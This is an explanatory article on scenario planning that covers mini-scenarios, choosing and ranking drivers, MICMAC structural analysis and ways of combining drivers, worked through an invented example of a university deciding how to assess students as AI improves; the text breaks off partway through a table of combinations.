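# Choosing drivers and testing mini-scenarios before writing full scenarios, in scenario planning and AI forecasting

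## What is a mini-scenario, and why make one before the full story?

In scenario planning, planners prepare for an uncertain future by describing several ways it could go and asking how a decision would fare in each. The method grew out of American defence planning and French public policy in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell later became its best-known user.

Some planners write each future as a complete story from the start. Others first sketch a larger number of futures in a few lines each, then write only the best two or three in full. David Mercer, a British management scholar, called these sketches mini-scenarios.

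### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the price of wool next year. A scenario describes one plausible future, which planners use to test decisions rather than to predict what will happen. Blyth and Young (1994) draw this distinction in *Scenario Analysis* and argue that much forecasting carries past conditions forward and so misses turning points. Even well-informed observers failed to foresee Iraq's invasion of Kuwait or the dismantling of apartheid. They also cite a review by the economist Freebairn, who found that long-term forecasts from formal models and from expert judgement were not significantly more accurate than naive forecasts, which project no change or the same change again. Over short periods, expert judgement was more accurate than the naive forecast.

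Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If wool growers believe a forecast of a shortage, they build up their flocks while buyers turn to cheaper fibres. The shortage may then never arrive, making a useful forecast look wrong.

Planners therefore judge a scenario by whether it is plausible, whether its parts fit together, and whether it helps with the decision. Shell presents its own scenarios as explorations of how the world could evolve "under different sets of assumptions". Some analysts, however, produce several alternative forecasts, call them scenarios and pick the most likely one. According to Blyth and Young, the leading practitioners regard this as outmoded and even dangerous. Picking one forecast brings back the single expected future that the exercise was supposed to question.

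### The dispute over the word

Scholars have complained for decades that the word "scenario" has no agreed meaning. In 1968 a RAND author named Brown described specialists who each insisted that other people's scenarios were something else, such as plans or assumptions. Military planners still tend to use the word for different paths to one expected result, whereas Shell's planners used it for different end points. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted more than two dozen techniques for making scenarios and regretted that most practitioners knew only one.

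Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, checked the complaint that the field is confused about what a scenario is. They searched a library of reports, books and articles for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", and found 405 passages. They set aside those that did not define anything and counted the words in the remaining 77 definitions. "Future" appeared in 53 of them. From the 26 most frequent terms they assembled a composite definition in which a scenario is a possible and plausible story or description about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. They concluded that the field is not really confused, and argued that authors lament the confusion mainly to justify adding another definition.

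That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. A word count can show that scholars share a vocabulary, but two planners may both write "plausible" and disagree about which scenarios qualify. Spaniol and Rowland acknowledge that plausibility remains contested. Their library also came mostly from one tradition, so agreement is less surprising than it would be across all traditions. In that tradition, known as intuitive logics, groups reason about causes and do not calculate probabilities.

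The words "story" and "narrative" together occur about 30 times in the 77 definitions, so at most about two-fifths of the definitions contain either word. Most therefore don't require a story in those words, and a short outline can qualify as a scenario before anyone has written it up.

### Four working terms

The focal question is the decision or issue planners want their scenarios to inform. In *Scenarios designed to improve decision making*, Duncan and Wack (1994) use a very concrete one, whether a Latin American oil producer should buy a small and somewhat inefficient refinery in the United States.

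A driver is a force that shapes the subject's future, stated as something that can turn out in more than one way. For the refinery, American demand for petrol would be a driver, because it could rise or fall over the plant's life.

A mini-scenario is a short, limited scenario that planners make quickly so they can test it and drop it if it is weak. A full narrative develops a scenario into a story, with events, actors and causes from now to the end date.

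Harvard Business Review (2013) summarises two of Shell's 1973 scenarios in about as much detail as a mini-scenario contains. In "Crisis Scenario", the world responds late to a coming energy gap, so oil prices spiral upward and producer governments take tight control of the industry through nationalisation. In "Dirigiste Solution", the governments of consumer countries intervene with public support, subsidising the energy industry, restricting consumption and encouraging conservation. These summaries were written after the scenarios were finished, but like a mini-scenario, they give the outcomes of a few drivers and a causal thread between them. That is enough to compare the two futures and ask what each would mean for a refinery. A full narrative of "Crisis Scenario" would also have to explain why the response came late, which governments nationalised first, and what the oil companies did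 in the meantime.

### Where the method came from

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, an American think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn wrote hypothetical sequences of events to help planners think about nuclear war, and he took the word "scenario" from film at the suggestion of the writer Leo Rosten. In France, the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger founded a separate school, *la prospective*, whose members described desirable futures to guide public policy. In 1967, Shell ran a study of the year 2000. Pierre Wack, an economist schooled in the French approach, began developing scenarios for practical use at Shell in 1971, and *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a short profile of Wack, gives equal credit to his colleague Ted Newland. Shell's planners issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more, about the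 likelihood of an energy shortage, nine months later. The oil shock that autumn made Shell's method famous. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) observe that almost every major shift in the field since Kahn has been a change in practice, with little theory to justify or even explain it.

### Mercer's six steps

The early methods were demanding. They usually needed a central planning staff, and scenarios gained a reputation for being difficult and expensive. Mercer tried to make them simpler in two papers of 1995, "Simpler scenarios" and "Scenarios made easy". He derived a sequence of six steps from the approach most common at Shell:

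1. Decide the drivers and assumptions.
2. Bring the drivers together into a workable framework.
3. Produce seven to nine mini-scenarios.
4. Reduce them to two or three scenarios.
5. Draft those scenarios.
6. Identify the issues that arise from them.

Planners start by looking for forces that could change the answer to the focal question, and they keep as drivers only those that could go more than one way. An important force whose outcome is already largely settled is a predetermined element, which planners state in the introduction because it holds in every scenario. They build the framework next because they have to work out which drivers influence each other before they can say which outcomes would occur together in a coherent future.

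The work stays rough through the fourth step. The planners write full narratives only at the fifth, after cutting the number of scenarios by more than half. In the last step, they return to the focal question and ask what problems and opportunities each scenario would create for the organisation. In *Robust strategies in a day*, Mercer (1997) later compressed the whole process, from first analysis to finished strategy, into one day.

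Future Screening, reporting on a June 2015 workshop, describes how Shell's own team also developed multiple scenarios for its "New Lens" project and then reduced them to two. One was driven by governments from the top down, and the other by decentralised innovation and reform. The team said that having two scenarios made it easier to engage outsiders. That reason supports ending with few scenarios, but it doesn't settle how polished the others should be before a planner drops them.

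### Other names, and methods without the stage

Authors have no common name for these early versions, and they use them in different ways. Duncan and Wack begin with a "rough sketch" of the main elements of several likely economic futures, then bring in managers to develop scenarios around the decision itself. The managers build on that sketch, whereas most of Mercer's mini-scenarios will not reach the fifth step as separate scenarios. Wack had also used "first-generation scenarios" for sets that merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties.

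Many published methods have no such stage. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, has its analysts list current assumptions, scan for early signs of change, map the system, identify the drivers and then develop scenarios. Spaniol and Rowland's 2019 article describes the process diagrams typical of the intuitive-logics school, in which one phase produces the scenarios and the next puts them to use. In the most popular technique, planners choose two drivers that are both important and hard to predict, give each two outcomes, and cross them to get four scenarios. This leaves little room for weeding out scenarios, because their number is fixed before anyone has sketched one.

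### The case for sketching first

The most obvious reason to write mini-scenarios first is cost. In *Strategic Scenario Construction Made Easy*, Duus describes scenario work in business as often cumbersome, involving large groups of consultants, employees and staff, so planners have good cause to avoid writing stories they will discard. How much mini-scenarios save depends on the alternative. If a full narrative costs *f* and a mini-scenario costs *m*, eight mini-scenarios followed by three narratives cost 8*m* + 3*f*. Eight narratives cost 8*f*, so starting with mini-scenarios is cheaper if each costs less than five-eighths of a narrative. That condition is easy to meet, but few organisations would write eight full narratives. Compared with writing four straight from a grid, starting with mini-scenarios saves money only if each costs less than an eighth of a narrative. Compared with writing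 three and stopping, it always costs more. The extra money buys a wider choice, so the cost argument applies to planners who already believe that their first three or four ideas may not be the right ones.

People also grow attached to finished stories. A team that has spent weeks on a narrative and shown it to the board will find it hard to admit that the premise is weak. Vivid, specific detail also tends to make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. If a story depends on ten developments, each with a 90 per cent chance given those before it, the chance of the whole story is about 35 per cent. Planners therefore have reason to examine the bare outline before adding detail, while its assumptions are still easy to see.

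A failed mini-scenario can reveal a driver missing from the list. Suppose the team studying the refinery sketches a future in which American demand for petrol falls but small refineries become more profitable. Nobody can explain how both could happen until someone suggests that new environmental rules might force competing plants to close. The team can then return to the first step and add the missing driver, having spent only an afternoon on the sketch. The same gap is easier to miss in a full narrative, because a skilled writer can cover it with a plausible incident.

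All three reasons are arguments, and published experiments provide only indirect evidence about them. The few experiments that Spaniol and Rowland mention in their 2018 review, such as Paul Schoemaker's work with business students on overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy, are about how scenario planning affects people's judgement. To test whether sketching first helps, a researcher would have to give comparable teams the same focal question, have some sketch mini-scenarios first and others write full scenarios immediately, and compare the scenarios each group kept. The argument about staff time is easier to test, because an organisation could check it against its own timesheets.

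There is also a serious objection to discarding scenarios early. A future that sounds absurd in three lines may become credible once someone has worked out its causes, and writing the story often reveals them. In 1994, Blyth and Young looked back on ten years of political and technological upheaval and noted that most of the changes had gone unforeseen, and that people had dismissed the few foreseen ones as implausible. A team that drops a mini-scenario merely because it sounds unlikely can make the same mistake more quickly. It is safer to drop one for a fault that more writing could not fix, such as having two outcomes that contradict each other or being irrelevant to the focal question.

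## How do planners find the drivers and choose among them?

In Mercer's first step, deciding on the drivers, planners gather a long list of things that might matter, reword each item so that it can turn out in more than one way, group the items that influence one another, and rank what is left by importance and uncertainty. A team may begin with eighty items and end with two or three drivers for its mini-scenarios, plus a few predetermined elements. The United Nations Development Programme's manual, *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026), follows much the same order, from horizon scanning to driver identification to driver prioritisation.

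A team can do this work through desk research or in a workshop. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, associate desk research with a firmer theoretical basis, and workshops with the participants' intuitive knowledge and their sense of owning the result. They argue that choosing factors always involves value judgements, because someone has to decide what is relevant. They therefore want planners to record their reasons for keeping or dropping each factor.

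An invented example, with made-up drivers and scores, shows how the steps fit together. In 2026, a university is deciding how to assess students in 2032. Many of its degrees depend on essays and projects that students write at home, where AI can help them or do all the work. New examination halls and courses take years to prepare, so the university has to choose before it knows how good AI will become.

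### Building the long list

Most teams start from a set of headings. The best known is PEST (political, economic, social and technological), and longer versions add law, the environment or demography. The headings remind engineers to think about politics, but do little more. Drawing on their work with business students and companies, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin report in *Teaching scenario planning* that such lists seldom produce new insights, because most entries are general statements that participants already know. Analysts at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, first map the system's variables and how they relate, then list the driving forces. A map of the university's problem would include students, markers, employers and the regulator, and the team could ask what acts on each of them.

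Interviews bring in knowledge that the team lacks. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, includes seven interview questions that Shell pioneered. The first is what the interviewee would ask a time-traveller who knew how things had turned out. People tend to answer with something important that they cannot predict, which is what the team is looking for. According to the manual, the first 12 to 15 interviews inside an organisation usually bring out most of the issues, so later ones are better held with outsiders.

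The Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight* (2019) gives the example of a chain of hardware shops that wants to grow. The project team interviews eight of the chain's senior managers and board members, then seven outsiders, including a psychologist who studies young shoppers and a historian of consumer behaviour.

In horizon scanning, planners search research, news and other publications for early signs of change. They can easily collect only what confirms their expectations, or whatever they happened to read last. The Asian Productivity Organization's manual tells researchers to look for the case against each popular trend, such as reasons self-driving cars might still be unpopular in ten years. Wright and colleagues write that participants often treat anything they find online as knowledge, without asking who produced it and why. For example, a university reading about an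 AI system's abilities would want to know whether the company selling the system had also run the tests.

A Delphi survey collects opinions from experts who do not see one another's names, so that a junior researcher can disagree with a famous one. In the version in *The Futures Toolkit*, 12 to 16 experts each suggest about ten issues. The organisers merge similar answers and send the list back. Each expert then picks the ten most important issues. The organisers count the choices, keep roughly the top 40 per cent, and ask the panel to rate those for importance and perhaps urgency. The process usually takes three to six months. A Delphi survey can also involve many more people, as when the UK's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to identify changes in the food system over the next ten years.

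Some teams instead start with the ghost scenario, which is the unstated future their current strategy assumes, and list whatever could keep it from happening.

### Turning topics into variables

The raw list mixes different kinds of items. The university's might include "chatbots", "the regulator" and "falling trust in degrees". "Chatbots" is a topic with no outcomes attached, while "falling trust in degrees" already assumes one. Planners restate both as variables with open outcomes. The manual from the Asian Productivity Organization has teams draw each uncertainty as a double-headed arrow and write opposite, plausible outcomes at its ends. It also warns against wording that assumes an answer. Asking how industry might "damage" a landscape rules out improvement, so the manual replaces "damage" with "affect".

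A team can easily combine two variables in one line by mistake. In the hardware example, the team labels one end of its economic line "growing/stable" and the other "declining/volatile". An economy can be both growing and volatile, so the line has no place for a decade of booms and crashes. The team would do better to list growth and stability separately until it has a reason to join them.

After this step, five of the university's items read as follows.

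| Driver | One outcome by 2032 | Another outcome by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI's ability to do coursework | AI does short assignments well but is unreliable on long projects | AI can do any coursework the university sets |
| B. Price of strong AI | Nearly every student can afford it | Only better-off students can afford it |
| C. Employers' reliance on degrees | About the same as in 2026 | Much lower |
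| D. The regulator's assessment rule | Universities choose their own methods | Most marks must come from supervised work |
| E. Number of 18-year-olds | Close to what past births imply | Far from it, because of migration |

### Grouping related items

A list of eighty variables is too long to rank sensibly, and many of its items overlap. Wright and colleagues describe how six students grouped 81 factors in the future of health and education in sub-Saharan Africa into eight clusters. The students wrote the factors on notes and moved them around on a wall for about an hour. The only rule was that arrows showing cause and effect, or order in time, had to connect every factor in a cluster to every other, directly or through a chain. The students then named each cluster. They kept all 81 factors to supply detail for the scenarios later.

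In *A scenario-based approach to strategic planning*, Wulf, Brands and Meissner (2011) rank the factors and then group them by theme. In a project on European airlines, they found six highly important and highly uncertain factors and put them into two groups. Economic growth, the spread of low-cost airlines and passengers' expectations about price and comfort became "price sensitivity of the customer base". Market openness, the airlines' political influence and geopolitical stability became "regulation of industry in Europe".

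Grouping by theme is quicker, but it can hide factors that have opposite effects. Economic growth should make passengers less sensitive to price, while more low-cost routes may make them more sensitive. A scenario with "high price sensitivity" could therefore mean a weak economy or plentiful cheap flights, and an airline might respond differently to each. If the team drew causal arrows, it would have to discuss that difference before choosing a name. Wulf and colleagues acknowledge that some uncertainties are too diverse to fit into two groups, and they advise leaving one or two out and bringing them back when describing the scenarios.

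### Ranking by importance and uncertainty

Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, described a chart for choosing among drivers, called the importance-uncertainty matrix. The team places each driver in a square, with importance to the focal question along one side and uncertainty about the outcome along the other. Important drivers that are fairly predictable are called predetermined elements, and important drivers that are hard to predict are called critical uncertainties. The team builds its scenarios from the critical uncertainties. It can use unimportant drivers as background detail or drop them.

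Organisations use the chart in different ways. Wulf and colleagues collect ratings from one to ten on both scales. Wright and colleagues ask participants to rank the drivers, first by impact and then by predictability. The UK government's worksheet *Driver Mapping* (2024) offers coloured dots for voting, and the workshop takes less than two and a half hours. *Pacific Pathfinder*, from SPC, an intergovernmental organisation of Pacific countries and territories, describes how 40 participants placed 13 categories of driver in the chart's four quarters. Important and certain drivers were "significant trends", important and uncertain ones were "critical uncertainties", and the two unimportant quarters were "important context" and "wait and watch".

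The wording of the uncertainty scale matters more than these differences. SPC's participants considered how certain they were that a category of driver would affect their organisation. Wright and colleagues tell participants to judge how predictable the outcome is, not whether something will happen. The university's staff could be sure that AI will affect assessment but have no idea how. Under SPC's wording they would classify AI as a significant trend, and a team that built scenarios only from critical uncertainties would have no scenarios about AI. The sample chart in *Driver Mapping* avoids this problem by using a scale from "The outcome is certain" to "The outcome is uncertain".

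Teams also have to decide how high a rating makes a driver important. When all the ratings bunch together, Wulf and colleagues cut off the unused ends of the scale to spread the drivers out, which they say only makes the chart clearer. That is true as long as the line between important and unimportant drivers stays at the same score. Suppose the importance ratings run from five to nine, and the team moves the line from 5.5, the middle of the old scale, to seven, the middle of the new one. A driver rated six then changes from important to unimportant, even though its rating is the same.

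Groups tend to identify too many predetermined elements. The Asian Productivity Organization's manual gives the example of technologies that connect people, which will certainly advance, though their pace and effects remain uncertain. Likewise, the university may be confident that AI will improve by 2032 without knowing whether AI will be able to complete a year-long project. The number of 18-year-olds in 2032 is much safer to treat as predetermined, because nearly everyone who will turn 18 that year was already about 12 in 2026, and only very large migration or a disaster would change the total much. The manual classes unlikely, disruptive events, such as a major cyberattack, separately as wildcards. Writers can use wildcards in a story, but they should not build the set of scenarios on them.

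In the example, the number of 18-year-olds goes into the predetermined corner, and the other four drivers are critical uncertainties. With two outcomes each, those four allow sixteen combinations. The team could simply discuss which of the four to use. *Defining the system and analysing its dynamics*, from the French foresight centre Futuribles, accepts discussion as one way to find the most influential variables, alongside a more systematic method called structural analysis.

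### Structural analysis

Michel Godet, the best-known later figure in the French school of scenario planning, developed this method with Jean-Claude Duperrin in 1974 for a study of nuclear energy in France. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, they objected that economic forecasters usually extrapolated trends or built models from a few quantities, whereas real processes involve many factors that are hard to measure. They wanted a way to rank such factors by their place in the whole system. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, says one of the main attractions of Godet's tools is that they can uncover "hidden variables", important factors that people miss when they rely on intuition.

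Arcade, Godet and colleagues set out the procedure in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*. The team lists up to about 80 drivers and writes a glossary so that everyone means the same thing by each name. For each ordered pair, it then asks how strongly driver *i* directly influences driver *j*. The answer, *m*(*i*,*j*), is 0 for no influence, 1 for weak, 2 for average and 3 for strong. With *n* drivers there are *n*(*n* − 1) questions, which makes 20 for the university's five drivers and 4,830 for a list of 70.

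Teams commonly make two scoring errors. They may record a direct influence when the effect passes through another driver on the list, or assume that one driver causes another because the two rise together, when a third is causing both. Arcade and colleagues also tell teams to be wary of scoring an influence in both directions, and to keep both directions only after a final check.

The university's team arrives at these scores. Each row contains the influence that one driver has on the others.

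| | A | B | C | D | E | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI's ability | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| B. Price of strong AI | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| C. Employers' reliance | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| D. Regulator's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | **1** |
| E. Number of 18-year-olds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | **1** |
| **Dependence** | **1** | **1** | **5** | **4** | **0** | |

The team gives AI's ability a 2 for its influence on employers and a 2 for its influence on the regulator. If AI can do any coursework, employers learn less from a degree based on coursework, and the regulator comes under pressure to require supervised exams. AI's ability and its price influence each other weakly, because more capable systems may cost more to run, and cheap computing lets a system spend longer on each assignment. The number of 18-year-olds affects employers slightly, because employers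 rely more on degrees to sort applicants when there are many applicants.

The sum of a driver's row measures its influence on the other drivers, and the sum of its column measures its dependence on them. Arcade and colleagues plot both sums on a chart and distinguish four main types of variable. Determinant variables have high influence and low dependence. Relay variables are high on both, so a change in one affects other variables, which may then affect it in turn. Result variables have low influence and high dependence, and autonomous variables are low on both. In the example, AI's ability is clearly a determinant variable, and its price comes closest to being another. Employers' reliance and the regulator's rule are result variables, and the number of 18-year-olds is autonomous.

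These sums count only direct effects. A driver that influences just one other may still matter greatly if that one influences everything else. To find indirect effects, analysts multiply the matrix by itself, a procedure Godet named MICMAC. In the squared matrix, the entry for drivers *i* and *j* is the sum of *m*(*i*,*k*) × *m*(*k*,*j*) over every intermediate driver *k*. AI's ability affects the regulator's rule through price (1 × 1) and through employers (2 × 1), so the entry is 3. The number of 18-year-olds has no direct effect on the rule but affects it through employers (1 × 1), so that entry is 1.

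Higher powers of the matrix cover longer paths. Arcade and colleagues report that the ranking usually settles once the paths are four or five steps long. In the university's squared matrix, the influence totals are 7, 7, 1, 1 and 1, and in the cubed matrix they are 11, 9, 1, 1 and 1. Price catches up with ability on two-step paths and falls slightly behind on three-step paths, while the other drivers stay far below both.

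On a system this small, the extra calculation changes little. It made more difference in a 65-variable study of an African country that Arcade and colleagues describe. The nature and quality of state intervention rose from eighth place by direct influence to second once the analysts counted indirect paths. The results of public aid rose from tenth to third, and the productivity of investment fell from third to tenth.

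Such changes are only as reliable as the scores behind them. The multiplication treats an average influence as twice a weak one, although the team chose the numbers only to rank influences. Arcade and colleagues also report that about 80 per cent of results confirm what the group already believed. They take this as partial validation of the method, but it is weak evidence because the same group supplied the scores. They find more value in the surprising 20 per cent, which they tell teams to question and explore. A surprise may be a real discovery or the result of a badly scored cell, and the team has to trace the paths of influence to find out which.

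A full study also takes three to six months. A seminar of no more than about a dozen people needs two or three days to fill in a matrix of 70 variables. A small team can work through five drivers in an afternoon, but only after cutting the list to five by some other method.

### What the university chooses

The team chooses AI's ability and the price of strong AI as its main drivers, because both are critical uncertainties and both influence the other items more than those items influence them. Changing any one cell by a point would leave these two in first and second place. The case for price is weaker than the case for ability, however, because if price lost a point of influence and the regulator's rule gained one, the two would tie at 2.

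The team keeps the regulator's rule as a driver because the decision depends on it. If most marks must come from supervised work, the university can no longer choose to rely on coursework, however cheap or capable AI becomes. Using the numbers alone, the team would have treated the rule as a result and worked it out from the other drivers. It does treat employers' reliance on degrees this way, because once it has made assumptions about AI's ability, AI's price and the rule, it can work out what employers would probably do in each scenario.

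The number of 18-year-olds goes into every scenario as a predetermined element. It helps determine how many students the university will have to examine, and therefore how many seats and markers it needs. An analyst who looked only at the structural analysis matrix might set it aside, since it has little effect on the other drivers. To make these choices, the team needed both structural analysis, which measures how drivers affect one another, and the importance-uncertainty matrix, which measures how much they matter to the decision.

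### How the choice goes wrong

Sometimes two drivers are so closely linked that they count as one. A team might list both how well AI can do coursework and how far markers can trust that students did their take-home work themselves. If greater ability always means less trust, only two of the four combinations are possible. Wright and colleagues have participants take two outcomes of each driver and ask whether all four pairings could occur. If one or two could not, they treat the drivers as a single dimension and tell the participants to choose another driver.

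That rule is a little strict. When only one pairing is impossible, three different futures remain, and merging the drivers loses one of them. The two drivers are fully equivalent only when each outcome of one can occur with just one outcome of the other. All four pairings of the university's main drivers are possible, since highly capable AI could be cheap, or expensive if computing stays scarce, and less capable AI could be either too. Arcade and colleagues treat overlapping drivers differently. They replace variables that influence each other in a loop with one "macro variable" to simplify the diagram. Applying this method mechanically would merge AI's ability with its price because of two weak scores, so it is safer to check the four pairings first.

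A team can also mistake an outcome for a driver, because people often care most about outcomes. When Wright's students worked on health and education in Africa, they first put children at the centre and rated the children's impact on the issue as major. On closer analysis, they saw that the children were greatly affected by events but had little power over them. A team can catch this mistake by asking what would make the item change. If the answer is other drivers on the list, the item is probably an outcome. A high column sum with a low row sum also suggests this.

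The organisation's own decision can slip into the list in the same way. The share of marks that the university awards for supervised exams will shape its future, but the scenarios are supposed to help it decide that share. Not every school of scenario planning would remove the decision at this stage. Hughes explains that the early French planners looked for points where the people using the scenarios could change the course of events, and Godet's matrix still includes variables inside the organisation. Planners who want to test a decision against outside conditions should leave it off the list of drivers.

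An omitted driver is harder to catch, because ranking can't add a driver that nobody listed. The best evidence on what people leave out comes from Frances O'Brien, who taught scenario planning at Warwick Business School. Wright and colleagues summarise what she found from fifteen years of courses with more than 1,000 participants. Students kept choosing economic factors such as interest rates and exchange rates, gave too much weight to whatever was in the news, and assumed that conditions they had always known, such as peace, would continue. These are a teacher's observations, without a comparison group, but they come from many similar exercises.

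O'Brien had participants brainstorm individually before grouping their ideas, and encouraged them to go beyond the PEST headings. She said this produced a richer set of factors. Wright and colleagues also bring in "remarkable people", outsiders who know enough to challenge the group's assumptions. For a study of cheap air travel in Europe, they would consider people who understand high-speed rail, European government or terrorism. These outsiders may persuade the team that something it considered settled is uncertain, or the reverse. In the university's case, a disability lawyer might ask whether courts will give some students a right to use AI in assessments. The team could record that as another influence on the regulator's rule. But outsiders cost money, and their expertise can be narrow. Planners who miss a driver may still find it when a mini-scenario fails to make sense, as the refinery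 team did.

Voting at the end brings familiar concerns back in, because people vote for what they recognise. A driver that only one participant understands gets one vote, even if that person is right. A single vote also has to express both importance and uncertainty, so an important but predictable driver can win. Still, voting is quick and seems fair, and the Asian Productivity Organization's manual uses it to choose critical uncertainties, though it recommends a conversation for groups of five or fewer. Red Analysis' *Revisiting influence analysis* points out more generally that planners can reintroduce bias when they cut down a list of variables, however carefully they compiled it.

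Several changes to the procedure reduce the problem. Wright and colleagues go round the room taking one idea from each person in turn, and allow only clarifying questions until nobody has anything to add. This protects unusual ideas while the group is building the list, but not when it shortens it. For that step, participants can rate importance and uncertainty separately and in private, as in a Delphi survey, and explain their ratings before anyone adds them up. *The Futures Toolkit* warns organisers not to keep only the highest-scoring issues, because some with low scores may need more research or become controversial later. It also helps to check the spread of the ratings, because an average may reflect nobody's view. If half the university's team rates the importance of the price of AI at two and the other half at nine, the average of 5.5 puts it in the middle of the chart.

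## How are drivers turned into mini-scenarios?

The university's team has chosen its drivers and now has to combine their outcomes into futures it can compare. According to *The current state of scenario development*, the most common technique, even among professional futurists, is probably judgement alone, with no formal method. Planners who want more structure can group drivers written on cards, cross two uncertainties in a grid, start from the future they expect and look for ways it could fail to happen, or list every combination of outcomes in a table.

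### Grouping cards into rough stories

Mercer's method needs little more than cards and a wall. The team groups its driver cards by how the drivers affect one another, much as Wright's students did with their notes, and works out roughly what each group might lead to. Some links are obvious, such as a new technology changing a market until a law restrains it, but others are guesses at this stage. Mercer expected a team to end up with seven to nine groups, each with a rough story, and these are his mini-scenarios.

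Suppose the university went back to its full list of eighty items. It might group the cards for the price of AI, student debt and part-time work into a story in which poorer students cannot afford the help that richer ones get. It might group employers' own tests, short courses and falling trust in degrees into another, in which employers start training school-leavers themselves. Both stories could come true in the same future, so Mercer's mini-scenarios can be fragments that a team later merges, whereas a grid or a table produces mutually exclusive alternatives.

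This approach suits a team with a long and varied list, especially if the links between drivers matter more than any two drivers alone. Duus objects that Mercer made the method so simple that it leaves too much to chance. Two teams with the same cards could form quite different groups, and neither could tell what it had missed.

In Duus's fourteen-step alternative, the team keeps ranking, dropping and combining drivers until two remain, then crosses them to get four scenarios. In a course at Copenhagen Business School, 22 part-time students in five groups produced 20 scenarios this way, and their evaluations of the course averaged 4.5 out of 5. Beginners can therefore complete the steps, but no group used Mercer's method, so the trial can't show which method produces better scenarios.

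### Crossing two uncertainties

Duus's method ends in the two-axis grid. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, credit Jay Ogilvy with developing the grid and Peter Schwartz with popularizing it. Both men helped found Global Business Network, an American consultancy. *The current state of scenario development* instead credits Pierre Wack at Shell in the 1970s.

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) gives an early example from Shell's French company, dated 1970. One axis was whether the availability of natural gas would be large or small. The other was whether France's oil regime, which favoured national companies, would stay the same or become more liberal. Wack's team soon found that describing all four futures in as much detail as a normal company plan would almost quadruple its work.

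Teams often choose the axes by vote. UK Government's *Scenarios* includes a workshop plan in which participants start with at least ten critical uncertainties and spend 45 to 60 minutes turning them into axes. They describe two opposite outcomes for each uncertainty, sort the axes into two categories, such as technological and social, and discuss which matter most in each category before voting. Sorting makes the two chosen axes less likely to measure nearly the same thing, but it can also rule out a strong pair. If the university classed both AI's ability and its price as technological, and took one axis from each category, it would have to drop one of its two main drivers.

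*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) summarises an eight-stage version of scenario planning that George Wright and George Cairns published in 2011. By the sixth stage, the team has defined extreme but plausible outcomes for its two main factors. It then fills the four quarters of the grid with short descriptions drawn from the other factors. Subgroups don't write storylines, which put events in order and explain what people do, until the last stage, so a team that pauses before then has four mini-scenarios.

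Futuribles' *Scenario Building* says that planners often use the grid to test medium- and long-term policies, and that it is quick and flexible. The grid is particularly useful for explaining scenarios to people who didn't help develop them, because they can see at once how the four differ. But it needs two drivers that matter more than the rest.

### Breaking the expected future

An organisation with a firm plan already has a ghost scenario, even if nobody has written it down. The team can list the assumptions in that scenario and ask what would make each one false. Each answer is the start of a mini-scenario.

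The university's present methods might rest on four assumptions: that AI will still be unreliable on long projects in 2032, that nearly every student will be able to afford it, that the regulator will let universities choose their own methods, and that employers will rely on degrees about as much as they do now. Breaking one assumption at a time gives four mini-scenarios, and the expected future makes a fifth. Breaking two at a time gives another six. In general, *k* assumptions give *k* single breaks and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 double ones. A team that stops at single breaks will miss futures in which two assumptions fail together, such as one in which AI can do any coursework but only better-off students can afford it.

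Shell used a similar approach in 1971. Its planners took their first scenario almost unchanged from the company's old planning system, and Wack called it "surprise-free". In the second, governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take. In the third, the rate of economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear energy took business from oil. Wack thought that a surprise-free scenario rarely came true but still belonged in the set, because managers could recognise their own outlook in it. If every scenario seemed alien, they would probably find the process threatening and reject it.

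The route therefore suits an organisation whose leaders are committed to a plan. It works less well when nobody agrees about what to expect, and it does not challenge any assumption the team fails to list. All four of Shell's scenarios assumed that producer governments would increase their tax take when they renegotiated an agreement in 1975, but the oil shock came two years earlier.

### Listing every combination

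In morphological analysis, the team gives each driver a column and writes its possible outcomes underneath. Taking one outcome from every column makes a combination. If the drivers have *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ outcomes, the number of combinations is *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ. The university has three drivers with two outcomes each, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A third outcome for AI's ability would make 12, and adding employers' reliance on degrees as a fourth driver with two outcomes would then make 24.

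The number grows quickly, as these totals show:

| Number of drivers | Two outcomes each | Three outcomes each | Four outcomes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives an example with six drivers and 4,800 combinations of outcomes. Seven drivers with six outcomes each produce 279,936 combinations, which he considers practically impossible to examine one by one. At a minute each, the work would take nearly 4,700 hours. Analysts therefore remove self-contradictory combinations, and Ritchey calls the rest the solution space.

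A table suits a team that has several drivers of similar importance and wants to know which futures it has left out. But the table covers only the outcomes the team wrote down. For example, none of the university's eight combinations includes AI that can complete any written project but can't do laboratory work, because that falls between the university's two outcomes for AI's ability.

The university chooses this approach because eight short sketches are manageable. In the table, "long projects unreliable" means that AI does short assignments well but cannot be trusted with long ones.

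| | AI's ability | Who can afford strong AI | Regulator's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long projects unreliable | Nearly every student | Universities choose |
| 2 | Long projects unreliable | Nearly every student | Most marks from supervised work |
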